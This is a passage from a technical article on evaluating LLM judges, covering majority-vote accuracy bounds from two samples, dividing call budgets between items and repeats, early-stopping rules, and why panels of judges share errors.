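Drawing nine samples is expensive when the prompt contains a long report or coding session. Liu shows how much an evaluator can learn from only two samples. The method applies to judges that choose between two verdicts, such as which of two answers is better or whether a requirement is met, and to majority votes among their verdicts.

The evaluator runs the judge twice on each labelled item. Let *a* be the share of items on which both calls are right, *b* the share on which exactly one is right, and *c* the share on which both are wrong. The accuracy of a single call is $a + b/2$.

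A third vote matters only when the first two disagree. If *t* is the chance that the third call is right on those items, accuracy with three votes is

$$V_3 = a + b\,t$$

Two calls do not reveal *t*, but they limit it. Liu's bounds on $V_3$ are equivalent to

$$\frac{b}{b+2c} \;\le\; t \;\le\; \frac{2a}{2a+b}$$

The lower limit is the chance that a second call is right when the first was wrong. The third call after a split pair must do at least this well, because the pair also contains a right call, which makes it more likely that the judge finds the item easy. Similarly, the upper limit is the chance that a second call is right when the first was right, because the wrong call in the pair makes an easy item less likely.

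Three votes are more accurate than one call when *t* is above one half. The lower limit on *t* is above one half exactly when *b* is greater than 2*c*. So if a judge is more than 50% accurate and pairs with exactly one correct call are more than twice as common as pairs with none, three votes must improve its accuracy, whatever the mix of easy and hard items. A judge that doesn't meet these conditions may still gain from three votes, but the two calls aren't enough to determine whether it does.

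### Two pilots of 200 items

The table applies the method to two invented pilots. In Pilot A, both calls are right on 130 items, one is right and the other wrong on 40, and both are wrong on 30. In Pilot B, the counts are 140, 50 and 10. The first four rows of results are calculated as if the counts were exact.

| | Pilot A (130, 40, 30) | Pilot B (140, 50, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| One-call accuracy | 75.0% | 82.5% |
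| Three votes | 73.0% to 82.3% | 87.9% to 91.2% |
| Unlimited votes | 55% to 95% | 84.5% to 100% |
| Gain from three votes | −2.0 to +7.3 points | +5.4 to +8.7 points |
| Three votes, with sampling uncertainty | 65.2% to 88.6% | 80.9% to 95.5% |
| Gain, with sampling uncertainty | −3.6 to +8.6 points | +1.0 to +9.6 points |

Pilot A fails the test because 40 is less than twice 30. The third call could be right on anywhere from 40% to 87% of the split items. At the low end, the judge would always be right on 58% of the items and have a success rate of 0.4 on the rest, so voting would lower its accuracy on those.

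The range for unlimited votes in Pilot A is wide because the judge's success rate on the split items may be very close to one half. Suppose the judge is always right on 55% of the items, always wrong on 5%, and right about half the time on the other 40%. This mix produces the observed counts. With unlimited votes, the judge gets all of that 40% right if its success rate on them is slightly above one half, for an accuracy of 95%, and all of them wrong if the rate is slightly below, for an accuracy of 55%. Two calls per item are too few to distinguish these cases.

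Pilot B passes easily, with 50 split pairs and 10 pairs in which both calls are wrong. The third call must be right on at least 71% of the split items. Even in the least favourable mix, the items on which the judge's answers vary have a success rate of 0.71, so voting improves accuracy on them.

### Adding the sampling uncertainty

Another 200 items from the same source would give different counts. Liu deals with this by allowing every set of true shares that is reasonably close to the observed ones. For *N* items, the 95% region contains the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that satisfy

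$$\frac{(a-\hat a)^2}{\hat a} + \frac{(b-\hat b)^2}{\hat b} + \frac{(c-\hat c)^2}{\hat c} \;\le\; \frac{5.99}{N-1}$$

where the hats mark the observed shares. (Liu writes the region in terms of one-call accuracy and *a*, which is equivalent. It also excludes shares that no mix of success rates could produce.) A program finds the lowest and highest bounds anywhere in the region, and these give the last two rows of the table.

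Pilot B still shows a gain, but the guaranteed gain falls from 5.4 points to 1.0. Only ten of its items had two wrong calls, so the large-sample approximation is rough. The evaluator has good reason to expect three votes to improve accuracy, but little idea by how much.

The interval for three-vote accuracy in Pilot B includes 82.5%, the accuracy of one call, but the interval for the gain excludes zero. A pilot that happens to contain easy items raises both accuracies and changes the gain much less. Subtracting one accuracy interval from the other would ignore the tendency of the two accuracies to rise and fall together.

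The same region applies to every number of votes, so an evaluator can compare three, five and seven votes and pick among them afterwards without widening the intervals. Comparing several prompts or judges does require wider intervals.

More items would narrow the region but not the bounds. Pilot A's range would still be 73.0% to 82.3% with a million items and the same shares. A third call per item would replace the range with a direct estimate, but would take 600 calls instead of 400. That is often the better choice for an evaluator who mainly wants to know about three votes. Two calls per item are most useful for ruling judges in or out with little compute, or when two runs are already on file.

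Calculating a single figure between the bounds requires an assumption about how success rates are distributed. The beta distribution that Yang and colleagues used gives 76.8% for Pilot A with three votes and 88.7% for Pilot B. Liu tested a similar model, in which item difficulty follows a normal distribution. Across 18 combinations of task, model and temperature, its forecasts from two calls missed the measured accuracy by 0.21 points on average at three votes and 0.22 at five. The largest miss was about 1.1 points in each case. Such forecasts are a reasonable guide for small *k*, but they cannot be checked far beyond the number of samples collected.

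### Results on QNLI and QQP

Liu tested three small models on two tasks, judging whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) and whether two questions are duplicates (QQP). The models answered 8,192 items from each task, five times per item, at three temperatures.

None of these 18 combinations passed the test, but six of them gained between 0.9 and 1.7 points from three votes, so failing the test is a poor reason to give up on voting.

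To see whether the test could establish a gain in practice, Liu used separate development data to choose two more set-ups, fixed them, and ran them on new items. In one, Llama 3.1-8B judged longer pairs of questions from QQP. In the other, Phi-4-mini answered QNLI questions, and a program drew one of eight wordings for each call. Both ran at a temperature of 2.0, which makes the calls disagree often. Liu then measured the actual gain with a third call on 1,024 of the items.

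| | Llama 3.1-8B, QQP | Phi-4-mini, QNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Both calls right | 2,868 | 3,665 |
| Exactly one right | 2,310 | 1,770 |
| Both wrong | 966 | 709 |
| One-call accuracy | 65.5% | 74.1% |
| Smallest gain at 95% joint confidence | 0.70 points | 0.72 points |
| Gain measured with a third call | 3.22 points | 4.65 points |
| 95% interval for the measured gain | 1.70 to 4.75 | 3.38 to 5.93 |

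Both gains were real and several times larger than the guaranteed minimum, which is low because it assumes the least favourable mix of items. A pilot needs enough items to detect gains of this size. The margin of error for Llama was about 1.5 points with 1,024 items, but with 200 it would have been about 3.5 points, which is larger than the gain.

A set-up that improves on one call is not necessarily the best available. On the 1,024 QNLI items, three votes with the varied wording reached 81.2%, but a single call with one direct question reached 84.3%. An evaluator who had tested only the varied wording would have used three times as many calls for lower accuracy.

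Two calls per item can also show that voting is hardly worth trying. A third vote affects the result only when the first two disagree, so three votes can change accuracy by at most half the share of pairs that disagree. When Qwen2.5-7B answered QNLI questions at a temperature of 0.2, only 51 of 8,192 pairs disagreed. After allowing for sampling uncertainty and for the 18 combinations examined, voting could raise accuracy by at most 0.46 percentage points with three votes and 0.47 with five.

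Voting can change which of two judges is more accurate. With one call on QNLI, Phi-4-mini at a temperature of 2.0 was 0.86 points less accurate than Llama 3.1-8B at 0.2. Phi led by 0.37 points with three votes and by 1.04 with five. Voting could correct many of Phi's errors because they occurred only occasionally, whereas Llama made nearly the same errors on every call. An evaluator who plans to take five votes should compare judges at five votes, because choosing by single-call accuracy here would have picked the judge that was slightly less accurate with five.

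### When the calls are not independent

Both methods assume that the samples on an item are independent once its success rate is fixed. A cache breaks this assumption by returning a stored response when the same request is repeated. The copies always agree, so the judge looks perfectly consistent and voting appears not to help.

Liu imitated such a cache on 128 arithmetic problems by repeating each of three fresh responses three times in a row. The first two calls agreed on every problem, and the estimated range for larger votes shrank to a single value. Actual accuracy differed from that value by up to 0.78 points, a modest error, but the range did not reflect it. Evaluators can look for this problem by checking whether separate calls return explanations that are identical word for word, which should be rare for long explanations at a temperature of 1.

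Each call should show the answers in a newly drawn random order, so that all calls follow the same procedure. If the first call always shows Answer 1 first and the second always shows Answer 2 first, the two calls have different success rates, and a split may reflect a preference for one position. A pilot with random orders estimates the curve for a judge used that way, so the final evaluation must use random orders too.

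## Dividing a fixed budget between items and repeats

An evaluator with a budget of 1,000 judge calls could score 1,000 items once each or 200 items five times each. The better choice depends on how the results will be used. If someone will act on individual verdicts, for example by discarding every answer that loses, each verdict needs to be right, and calls on one item don't improve the verdict on another. If the evaluator only wants an average over a benchmark, errors on individual items partly cancel out, and new items usually improve the estimate more than repeats do.

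### The variance of a benchmark average

Let *m* be the number of items and *k* the number of calls per item. As before, $\tau^2$ is the variance between items in the judge's long-run scores, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of single scores around an item's long-run score. The variance of the benchmark average is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2}{mk}$$

Adding items reduces both variance terms, whereas adding repeats reduces only the second. With a budget of *B* = *mk* calls, the variance equals $(k\tau^2 + \sigma^2)/B$, which grows with *k*. One call per item therefore gives the most precise estimate whenever new items cost nothing to obtain.

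About 55% of the variance in Yagubyan's scores was between items and 45% was within them. The table applies that split to a benchmark that starts with 100 items and one call per item.

| Items | Calls per item | Total calls | Variance of the average, relative to the first row | 95% margin of error, in points out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
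| 250 | 2 | 500 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.55 | 0.13 |

With five times as many calls, an evaluator can cut the variance by a factor of about 1.6 by repeating the original 100 items, or by a factor of 5 by adding new items. Even unlimited repeats of the original items would cut it by a factor of only 1.8.

That limit equals $1 + \sigma^2/\tau^2$. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured it by running 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and checking the programs with automatic tests. The median limit was 1.34, so unlimited repeats would narrow a typical model's confidence interval by at most 14%. Repeats helped little because, on about 80% of the problems, the five programs either all passed or all failed. The temperature was 0.3, and repeats would probably have removed more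 noise at a higher one.

Repeats help even less with some judges. For right-or-wrong verdicts, they can reduce the variance of average accuracy by at most a factor of $1/\rho$, where *ρ* is the correlation between samples. Yang and colleagues measured correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 judges on LLMBar, which imply that unlimited repeats would reduce the variance by only 3% to 6%.

If a judge favours one system's answers, adding items can make the average more precise but won't remove the preference. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) treats this preference as a separate source of variance that only additional judges can reduce.

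### When repeats are worth buying

New items are seldom free. Measuring a judge's accuracy requires a human label for each one, and some fields have few suitable items at any price. If an item costs $c_{\text{item}}$ to obtain and a judge call costs $c_{\text{call}}$, the number of calls per item that gives the most precise average, as Zhou and colleagues derive it, is

$$k^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\cdot\frac{c_{\text{item}}}{c_{\text{call}}}}$$

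Suppose a labelled item costs 50 cents, a call costs one cent and the variance again splits 55 to 45 between items and repeats. The formula gives an optimum of 6.4 calls per item. On a budget of $100, six calls on each of 178 items produce a variance 31% lower than one call on each of 196. The exact number of calls matters little, since three per item reduce the variance by 27% and ten by 30%. With this split, making a second call per item lowers the variance on a fixed budget once an item costs more than about 2.4 times as much as a call.

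Repeats are also the right use of the budget when the evaluator cares only about a fixed set of items. A team that runs the same 500 prompts on every version of its product may want to know how the versions compare on those prompts, not on all the prompts it could have chosen. The between-item term then drops out, leaving a variance of $\sigma^2/(mk)$, so running each item five times instead of once reduces the variance by a factor of five. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) recommends multiple runs because benchmark items are usually fixed.

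The two aims also need different confidence intervals. When Zhou and colleagues treated all 495 runs of a model as independent, the interval was about half as wide as it should have been for predicting performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as it should have been for describing performance on the 99 problems tested.

Comparing two systems on the same items falls between these cases. Judge noise makes up a larger share of the variance that remains in paired differences, so repeats help more than the budget split for a single system suggests.

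Two calls per item are enough to estimate both variances. For right-or-wrong verdicts, $\sigma^2$ is half the share of pairs with exactly one correct call. In Pilot A from the previous section, 40 of 200 pairs had exactly one correct call, so $\sigma^2$ is 0.10. The total variance of a single verdict is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, so $\tau^2$ is 0.1875 − 0.10 = 0.0875.

### A steady average of unsteady scores

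*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested how much repeated judging changes the average score on a benchmark of 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten facts. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, marks each listed fact as correct or incorrect, and a program turns the marks into a score from 0 to 1 for each question. The judge scored the same answers five times at temperature 0.7.

| Model that wrote the answers | Lowest average | Highest average | Questions whose score changed |
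|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.3465 | 0.3473 | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2794 | 0.2811 | 12.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.2526 | 0.2536 | 10.1% |

The averages moved by at most 0.0017, although 10% to 14% of the questions received more than one score. If errors are independent, averaging over 9,045 questions divides their standard deviation by 95. A typical error of about 0.07 per question could therefore produce the widest range in the table.

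Scoring every answer five times would waste calls if the goal is only to rank these models. A single run is less satisfactory for finding out which questions a model answered correctly, because about one score in eight can change between runs.

The check measures only the judge's noise, because each model wrote its answers once. Changing the judge had a larger effect than rerunning the same one. With Qwen 3.5 27B as the judge, Claude Opus 4.6's average rose by about 0.015, nearly nine times the widest range between runs.

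### What Nowak's equal split is for

*Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (Nowak, 2025) recommends dividing a budget roughly equally between items and repeats. This differs from the advice to use one call per item because Nowak wants to estimate how often a model disagrees with its own most common verdict, which doesn't involve human labels. If the model answers yes on an item with probability *p*, that rate is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, which is the item's long-run flip rate.

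Too few repeats make the estimated flip rate too low, and adding items does not correct this. With one call per item, the estimate is always zero because there is no second verdict to compare. With two calls on an item whose verdicts split 80 to 20 in the long run, the two verdicts differ 32% of the time. The estimated flip rate is then 50%, and otherwise it is zero, so it averages 16% when the true rate is 20%.

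Nowak shows that the expected squared error of the estimated average is at most

$$\frac{1}{8m} + \frac{1}{\pi k} + \frac{1}{2mk}$$

The first term comes from the choice of items, and the second from the bias that only repeats reduce. For a budget of *B* calls, the bound is lowest with $m = \sqrt{\pi B/8}$ items and $k = \sqrt{8B/\pi}$ calls per item. With 1,000 calls, that means about 20 items with 50 calls each. "Equal" is a loose description of this split because, although both numbers grow with the square root of the budget, the number of calls per item is about 2.5 times the number of items.

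An average score or accuracy has no such bias, because a single call gives the right value on average. An evaluator who used Nowak's split to measure average accuracy would have 20 items, which is far too few.

Even for measuring instability, the split may include more repeats than necessary. The bound covers the worst case, in which the model's answers are evenly divided on every item, and the bias is much smaller on items where the model usually gives the same answer. An evaluator can also measure the chance that two runs differ, instead of the flip rate. Two calls per item are enough to estimate that chance without bias, so the rest of the budget can go towards more items.

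### Stopping early on easy items

When every verdict matters, the evaluator can save calls by taking fewer samples on items where the judge hardly varies. The most cautious method, used in *EMS* (2026) for voting among several models, stops once the remaining votes cannot change the verdict. With five planned votes and two possible answers, it stops as soon as one answer has three votes. An item with a success rate of 0.95 then takes 3.2 calls on average, and one with a success rate of 0.6 takes 4.1.

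Larger savings require some risk that later votes would have changed the result. Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, introduced an early rule of this kind, Adaptive-Consistency. After each response, a program calculates how likely it is that the leading answer really is more common than the runner-up. The calculation starts from the assumption that every split between the two is equally likely. If the leader has $v_1$ votes and the runner-up $v_2$, the probability works out as

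$$1 - \frac{1}{2^{\,v_1+v_2+1}} \sum_{i=0}^{v_2} \binom{v_1+v_2+1}{i}$$

Sampling ends when this probability passes a threshold, which the researchers set at 95%, or when the number of samples reaches a maximum. Suppose a judge compares two answers and its third vote differs from the others:

| Call | Vote | Count | Probability that Answer 1 is the judge's more common verdict | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
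| 1 | Answer 1 | 1–0 | 75.0% | Continue |
| 2 | Answer 1 | 2–0 | 87.5% | Continue |
| 3 | Answer 2 | 2–1 | 68.8% | Continue |
| 4 | Answer 1 | 3–1 | 81.3% | Continue |
| 5 | Answer 1 | 4–1 | 89.1% | Continue |
| 6 | Answer 1 | 5–1 | 93.8% | Continue |
| 7 | Answer 1 | 6–1 | 96.5% | Stop and return Answer 1 |

Without the dissenting vote, sampling would have ended at 4–0, which gives a probability of 96.9%. A count of 3–0 gives 93.8%, just short of the threshold. An evaluator who had planned three calls per item therefore saves no calls with this rule, and one who had planned five saves at most one per item.

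Position preference can make early stopping unreliable. If the first four calls all show Answer 1 first, they may agree only because the judge prefers the first position. The evaluator can avoid this by alternating the order of the answers and applying the stopping rule only after each complete pair of calls. Taking samples one after another is also slower than requesting them all at once, and the evaluator may lose a discount for having the prompt processed once for all samples.

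### Choosing the lead from past splits

The 95% threshold does not reliably indicate the error rate, because Adaptive-Consistency doesn't take into account how a model's answers usually split. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (Huang, Ma and Zhou, 2026) simulated a question whose most common answer had a probability of 50% and whose runner-up had 20%. At the 95% threshold, Adaptive-Consistency found the most common answer 99.5% of the time but used 24.6 responses on average. A rule given the probabilities in advance found it 96.2% of the time with 12.1 responses. At a 70% threshold, Adaptive-Consistency always stopped after one response and found the most common answer only half the time.

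Huang and colleagues instead use past questions to estimate which splits are likely. With only two possible verdicts and a known split, the best rule is simply to wait for a certain lead. If the more common verdict has probability $p_1$ and the acceptable error is *δ*, the lead must be at least

$$\frac{\log\left((1-\delta)/\delta\right)}{\log\left(p_1/(1-p_1)\right)}$$

rounded up to a whole number. For an error of 5%, this gives:

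| Judge's long-run split | Lead needed | Average number of calls |
|---|---|---|
| 95 to 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 90 to 10 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 80 to 20 | 3 | 4.8 |
| 60 to 40 | 8 | 37 |

The evaluator does not know the split for a new item, so the method weights each candidate split by how well it fits the votes so far. The method works best when past items resemble new ones. Huang and colleagues leave open how well it performs when the estimated splits are biased.

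### Rules with a guarantee or a fixed total

An evaluator who checks the count after every vote gives an unusual streak many chances to end the sampling too soon. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, propose a rule called the Martingale Majority Certificate, whose error guarantee holds however often the evaluator looks. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) gives its approximate boundary. After *n* votes, the leader's votes must exceed all the others combined by about

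$$\sqrt{2n\left(\log\tfrac{1}{\epsilon} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log n\right)}$$

where *ε* is the acceptable error and the logarithms are natural. At an error of 5%, this takes about nine unanimous votes, or a count of 21 to 4 after 25. Adaptive-Consistency would have stopped after four unanimous votes. The guarantee also depends on independent samples, so a cache would invalidate it.

Other rules with a guarantee can need far more samples. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) derives one that needs at least 53 unanimous samples at the same error level. Its experiments used a rule that can stop after nine samples but lacks the guarantee.

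On questions with many possible answers, the Martingale Majority Certificate requires the leading answer to beat the runner-up and to outweigh the less common answers combined. *CITE* (2026) points out that the second condition can fail when the leading answer has only 20% to 30% of the votes. A judge with two possible verdicts doesn't have this problem, because the leading verdict has only one rival.

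*Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) presents a stopping rule for questions whose possible answers are unknown. The rule allows for answers that have not appeared yet and stops sampling when the evidence for the leading answer is strong enough. The evaluator sets the required strength and a maximum number of samples.

These rules all decide item by item, so the total number of samples is unknown in advance. Blend-ASC, which Feng and colleagues built from their analysis of margins, starts with a fixed total and divides it across items. It gives each new sample to an item whose leading answer is still uncertain. Early on, it ranks the items' uncertainty mainly with the Adaptive-Consistency calculation. As the budget runs down, it gives more weight to a stricter calculation that works better with many samples.

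Items with nearly even splits can use up most of a fixed budget, so Blend-ASC stops sampling any item that has received more than 16 times the average number of samples. Feng and colleagues also worked out the best allocation for an evaluator who knew every item's margin beforehand. It gives the closest items no samples, because the samples needed to settle one of them would settle many other items.

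### How much the rules save

The reported savings come from question answering and code generation, not from judging, and each depends on the alternative:

| Rule | Reported result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive-Consistency | 3.3 times fewer responses on average, up to 7.9 times | A fixed number, usually 40 |
| Martingale Majority Certificate | A guaranteed error rate, at about nine unanimous votes for 5% | Rules without a guarantee |
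| Blend-ASC | 6.8 to 6.9 times fewer at temperature 0.8, and 3.1 to 4.0 times fewer at 1.0 | 64 or 128 responses |
| Best-of-∞ | An average of 3 responses matched a fixed 10, and about 10 matched a fixed 100 | A fixed number |
| Optimal Bayesian stopping | 1.6 to 5.3 times fewer at 95% confidence, and 1.3 to 1.5 times fewer at 99% | Adaptive-Consistency |

Adaptive-Consistency reached its average saving over 17 sets of reasoning and coding problems while losing less than 0.1 points of accuracy. This is good evidence that 40 responses are too many for most questions. It is much less relevant to a judge with *k* = 5, because at least one call is always needed and so no rule can cut five calls by a factor of 6.8.

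In the same tests, Blend-ASC had a modest advantage over the older method, Adaptive-Consistency. At temperature 0.8, Adaptive-Consistency needed 5.9 times fewer responses to match a vote of 64, and Blend-ASC needed 6.8 times fewer. The gap was wider against a vote of 128, at 5.0 times fewer for Adaptive-Consistency and 6.9 for Blend-ASC.

The figures for optimal Bayesian stopping come from three models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. At 95% confidence, the method stopped after one response for two of the models, because a single response had usually matched the most common answer on past questions. Accuracy was 0.5 to 1.8 points lower than with Adaptive-Consistency. At 99% confidence, it ranged from 0.7 points lower to 0.5 points higher.

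Komiyama and colleagues' figures are for GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500. They found a smaller saving in tokens than in responses, because the easy problems where sampling stops early also tend to have short responses. A judge may show the same pattern if it writes less about clear cases.

### Confident and wrong

Under all these rules, an item counts as easy when the judge's votes agree. Suppose a judge picks the wrong answer 95% of the time on an item. The first four votes will all be wrong with probability 0.81, and in that case Adaptive-Consistency will stop with 97% confidence in the wrong verdict. Even the rules with guarantees certify only that a verdict is the judge's most common one. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) likewise concludes that agreement cannot establish correctness without labels.

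Feng and colleagues measured Blend-ASC's savings only on questions whose most common answer was correct, so this problem doesn't appear in their results. Huang and colleagues list it as an open question. The problem is also consistent with the earlier failures of Bahuguna's agreement gate, which used fewer responses but didn't raise accuracy, and Lail and Markham's attempt to allocate extra calls by variance.

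Stopping early sometimes gives a correct answer when a longer vote would have given a wrong one. On CommonsenseQA, the most common answer was correct 87.6% of the time, and one of the two most common was correct 93.3% of the time. A short vote occasionally picks the second most common answer, but only by chance, and the votes give no way to tell when that answer is correct.

An evaluator with a labelled pilot can test a stopping rule without making new calls. A program draws each item's stored verdicts in random order, applies the rule, and records the number of calls and whether the verdict was correct. Repeating this many times shows how many calls the rule saves and how accurate it is compared with a fixed vote, including on items where the judge is confidently wrong.

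## What to change when more samples no longer help

More samples can't fix some errors, because the model, the prompt or the item itself leads the judge to the same wrong verdict each time. To remove these errors, the evaluator has to change something else, such as the prompt, the model, the amount of reasoning or the use of human labels. Each change removes a different kind of error, so the evaluator first needs to know which kind is left.

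### Recognising shared errors

Shared errors produce three signs together in a labelled pilot: repeated runs give the same verdicts, accuracy stays flat as *k* grows, and the judge gets the same items wrong in every run. The third sign matters most, because stable verdicts may all be right, and accuracy can stay flat when gains on some items cancel losses on others.

Suppose a judge chooses between two answers on 200 items, with nine samples for each item:

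| Correct samples out of nine | Items | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 130 | Right |
| 5 to 8 | 22 | Right |
| 1 to 4 | 13 | Wrong |
| 0 | 35 | Wrong |

The majority vote is right on 152 of the 200 items (76%). Of its 48 errors, 35 are on items the judge got wrong all nine times. If the judge had a one-half chance of getting an item right each time, it would fail all nine times with a probability of only 1 in 512, so bad luck can't explain 35 such items. Even if more votes corrected the other 13 errors and introduced no new ones, accuracy would only reach 82.5%.

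The judge's explanations for those 35 items usually suggest what to try next:

| What the failing items have in common | Change to test |
|---|---|
| The verdict reverses when the answers change places | A position swap |
| The explanations ignore something the human labels depend on | An added criterion |
| The explanations miss a mistake that careful checking would find | Longer reasoning |
| Another model gets the items right | A different judge, or a panel |
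| The human raters disagreed with one another | Better labels |
| Scores are too high or too low by a similar amount everywhere | A correction based on human labels |

It makes sense to check the labels before changing the judge. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built SAGE, a test of how consistently a judge compares answers. They also had 20 graduate students judge answer pairs from 50 of its questions. Each pair was shown in both orders, with a different student judging each order. On closely matched answers, the two students contradicted each other on 33% of pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of 13 models, contradicted itself on 25% of pairs in the full set. If a single person labelled such items, some of the judge's apparent errors are differences of taste.

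Merging several people's labels into one hides their disagreement. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that judges can then appear to match or surpass humans when the raters disagree. An evaluator who keeps the individual ratings can check whether the judge's stable errors fall on items where people agreed.

### Nine judges and two effective votes

A panel replaces repeated samples from one judge with one verdict from each of several models. It can correct an error only if enough of its members get the item right, so its benefit depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

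In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured that overlap for nine models from seven developers. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of three datasets supplied 1,000 items with 100 human labels per item, and the most common label counted as the correct answer. Kohli calculated the correlation between each pair of judges' errors, which is 1 if they fail on exactly the same items and 0 if their errors are unrelated.

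The average correlation, *ρ*, determines how many independent votes the panel is worth. As with repeated samples of one item, the correlation multiplies the variance of an average by $1+(n-1)\rho$. Dividing the number of judges, *n*, by that factor gives the number of effective votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

On the first dataset, MNLI, the average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Five judges already give 1.95, and adding more judges with this correlation can never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

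Nine samples from one judge can provide even fewer effective votes. The Qwen3 judges that Yang and colleagues tested had correlations of at least 0.944 between samples, for which the formula gives at most 1.05. The tasks differ, but the comparison suggests that a second model usually adds more information than a second sample.

Kohli also simulated how accurate the panel would be if its members voted independently, keeping each judge's error pattern on items of similar difficulty. The last row of the table shows results from a separate test in which the judges chose the better of two answers.

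| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel | Best single judge | Independent votes (simulated) | Shortfall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 22.0 |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 14.0 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 7.6 |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 6.8 |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by two items in 1,000. On the other datasets it was 2.5 to 6.5 points worse, because a majority vote overrules the best judge whenever most of the others share an error.

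The shortfall partly depends on how Kohli defined difficulty. The simulation grouped items into three levels by how much people disagreed about them, but an item can be easy for people and still mislead most models. Using ten levels explained more of the shortfall, though at least 66% of it remained on every dataset. The direct comparison with the best judge needs no simulation and is the stronger evidence.

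All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and on 29 of those they gave the same wrong answer. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. A unanimous answer from different models is therefore more reliable than a split one, but far less reliable than it would be if the nine judges made independent errors.

Choosing judges from different developers did little to reduce the overlap in their errors. Models from the same developer had error correlations of about 0.44, while models from different developers averaged 0.39. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers. More elaborate voting rules also helped little. The best stable rule closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even when Kohli used the correct labels to set the weights.

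### What 32 judges add

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) extended the test to 32 models on the same three collections of items. By Kohli's measure, the 32 judges were worth only 1.97 to 2.23 votes.

They also measured how well the panel reproduces the full spread of human opinion, since people often disagree about these items. Suppose 60% of people choose one label, 30% a second and 10% a third. The expected squared distance between one random person's label and those shares is 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54, and for the average of *m* people it is 0.54/*m*. If the squared distance between the panel's shares and the human ones is 0.18, the panel is equivalent to 0.54/0.18 = 3 human labels on that item. Averaged over each dataset, the 32 judges were equivalent to between 2.3 and 3.75 human labels. Extrapolating the curve to an unlimited number of similar judges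 raised the highest figure only to 3.99.

Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points by replacing at most two members. The models they added ranked between 15th and 32nd on their own. The models they removed were among the six best but duplicated other strong members. An evaluator needs labels to select a panel this way, and should confirm such a small gain on other items.

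### Judges built differently that fail on the same items

A model with a different design might make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this with Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. The paper compared Jev with three language-model judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on 5,003 ratings from seven benchmarks.

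The judges made largely the same errors. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors on rating scales, the three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%). If their errors had been independent, about 50.3% of the verdicts would have repeated it. The median verdict of several judges was never reliably more accurate than the best judge among them. Passing Jev's uncertain verdicts to a language model gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen on the same data.

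Some of these shared errors may come from the labels or the instructions. Of the 72 confident errors on items with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. On ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners, 36.3% of the human ratings were in the top two levels, but Jev and the three language models each put at most 4.2% of their ratings there. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria. If so, more judges given the same criteria would repeat the error, but showing them sample essays for each level might correct it.

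Replacing the judge greatly improved accuracy on those essays. Perplexity's Decider, another model that returns only probabilities, matched 51.0% of the human ratings in its better configuration, compared with 14.1% for Luna and 29.8% for Gemini. A human rater matched the average of the other raters 51.4% of the time. The researchers could not explain the Decider's advantage, which did not hold on every benchmark. Testing several candidate judges on a labelled pilot can therefore help more than combining them.

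### When a panel does better than one judge

Other studies have found that panels help. An influential early paper, *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga et al., 2024), reported that panels of smaller, diverse models did better than a single large judge across six datasets. Kohli argues that this does not conflict with the newer results, because Verga and colleagues compared panels with the average judge, not the best one. Kohli's own panel also beat its average member, scoring 72.0% on MNLI when its nine judges averaged 67.5%. A panel is therefore useful to an evaluator who has no labels and might otherwise pick a weak judge, but less useful to one with enough labels to identify the best judge.

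*Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Jury-on-Demand, a system that beat the best single judge. For each of ten models, a separate program trained on human labels predicts whether the model's score will be close to the human score, using features such as length, vocabulary and topic. The system then selects the judges with the highest predicted reliability for each item and weights their scores accordingly.

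On one task, checking whether an answer was supported by its source documents, the researchers compared the methods by Kendall's tau, a measure of how closely two rankings agree:

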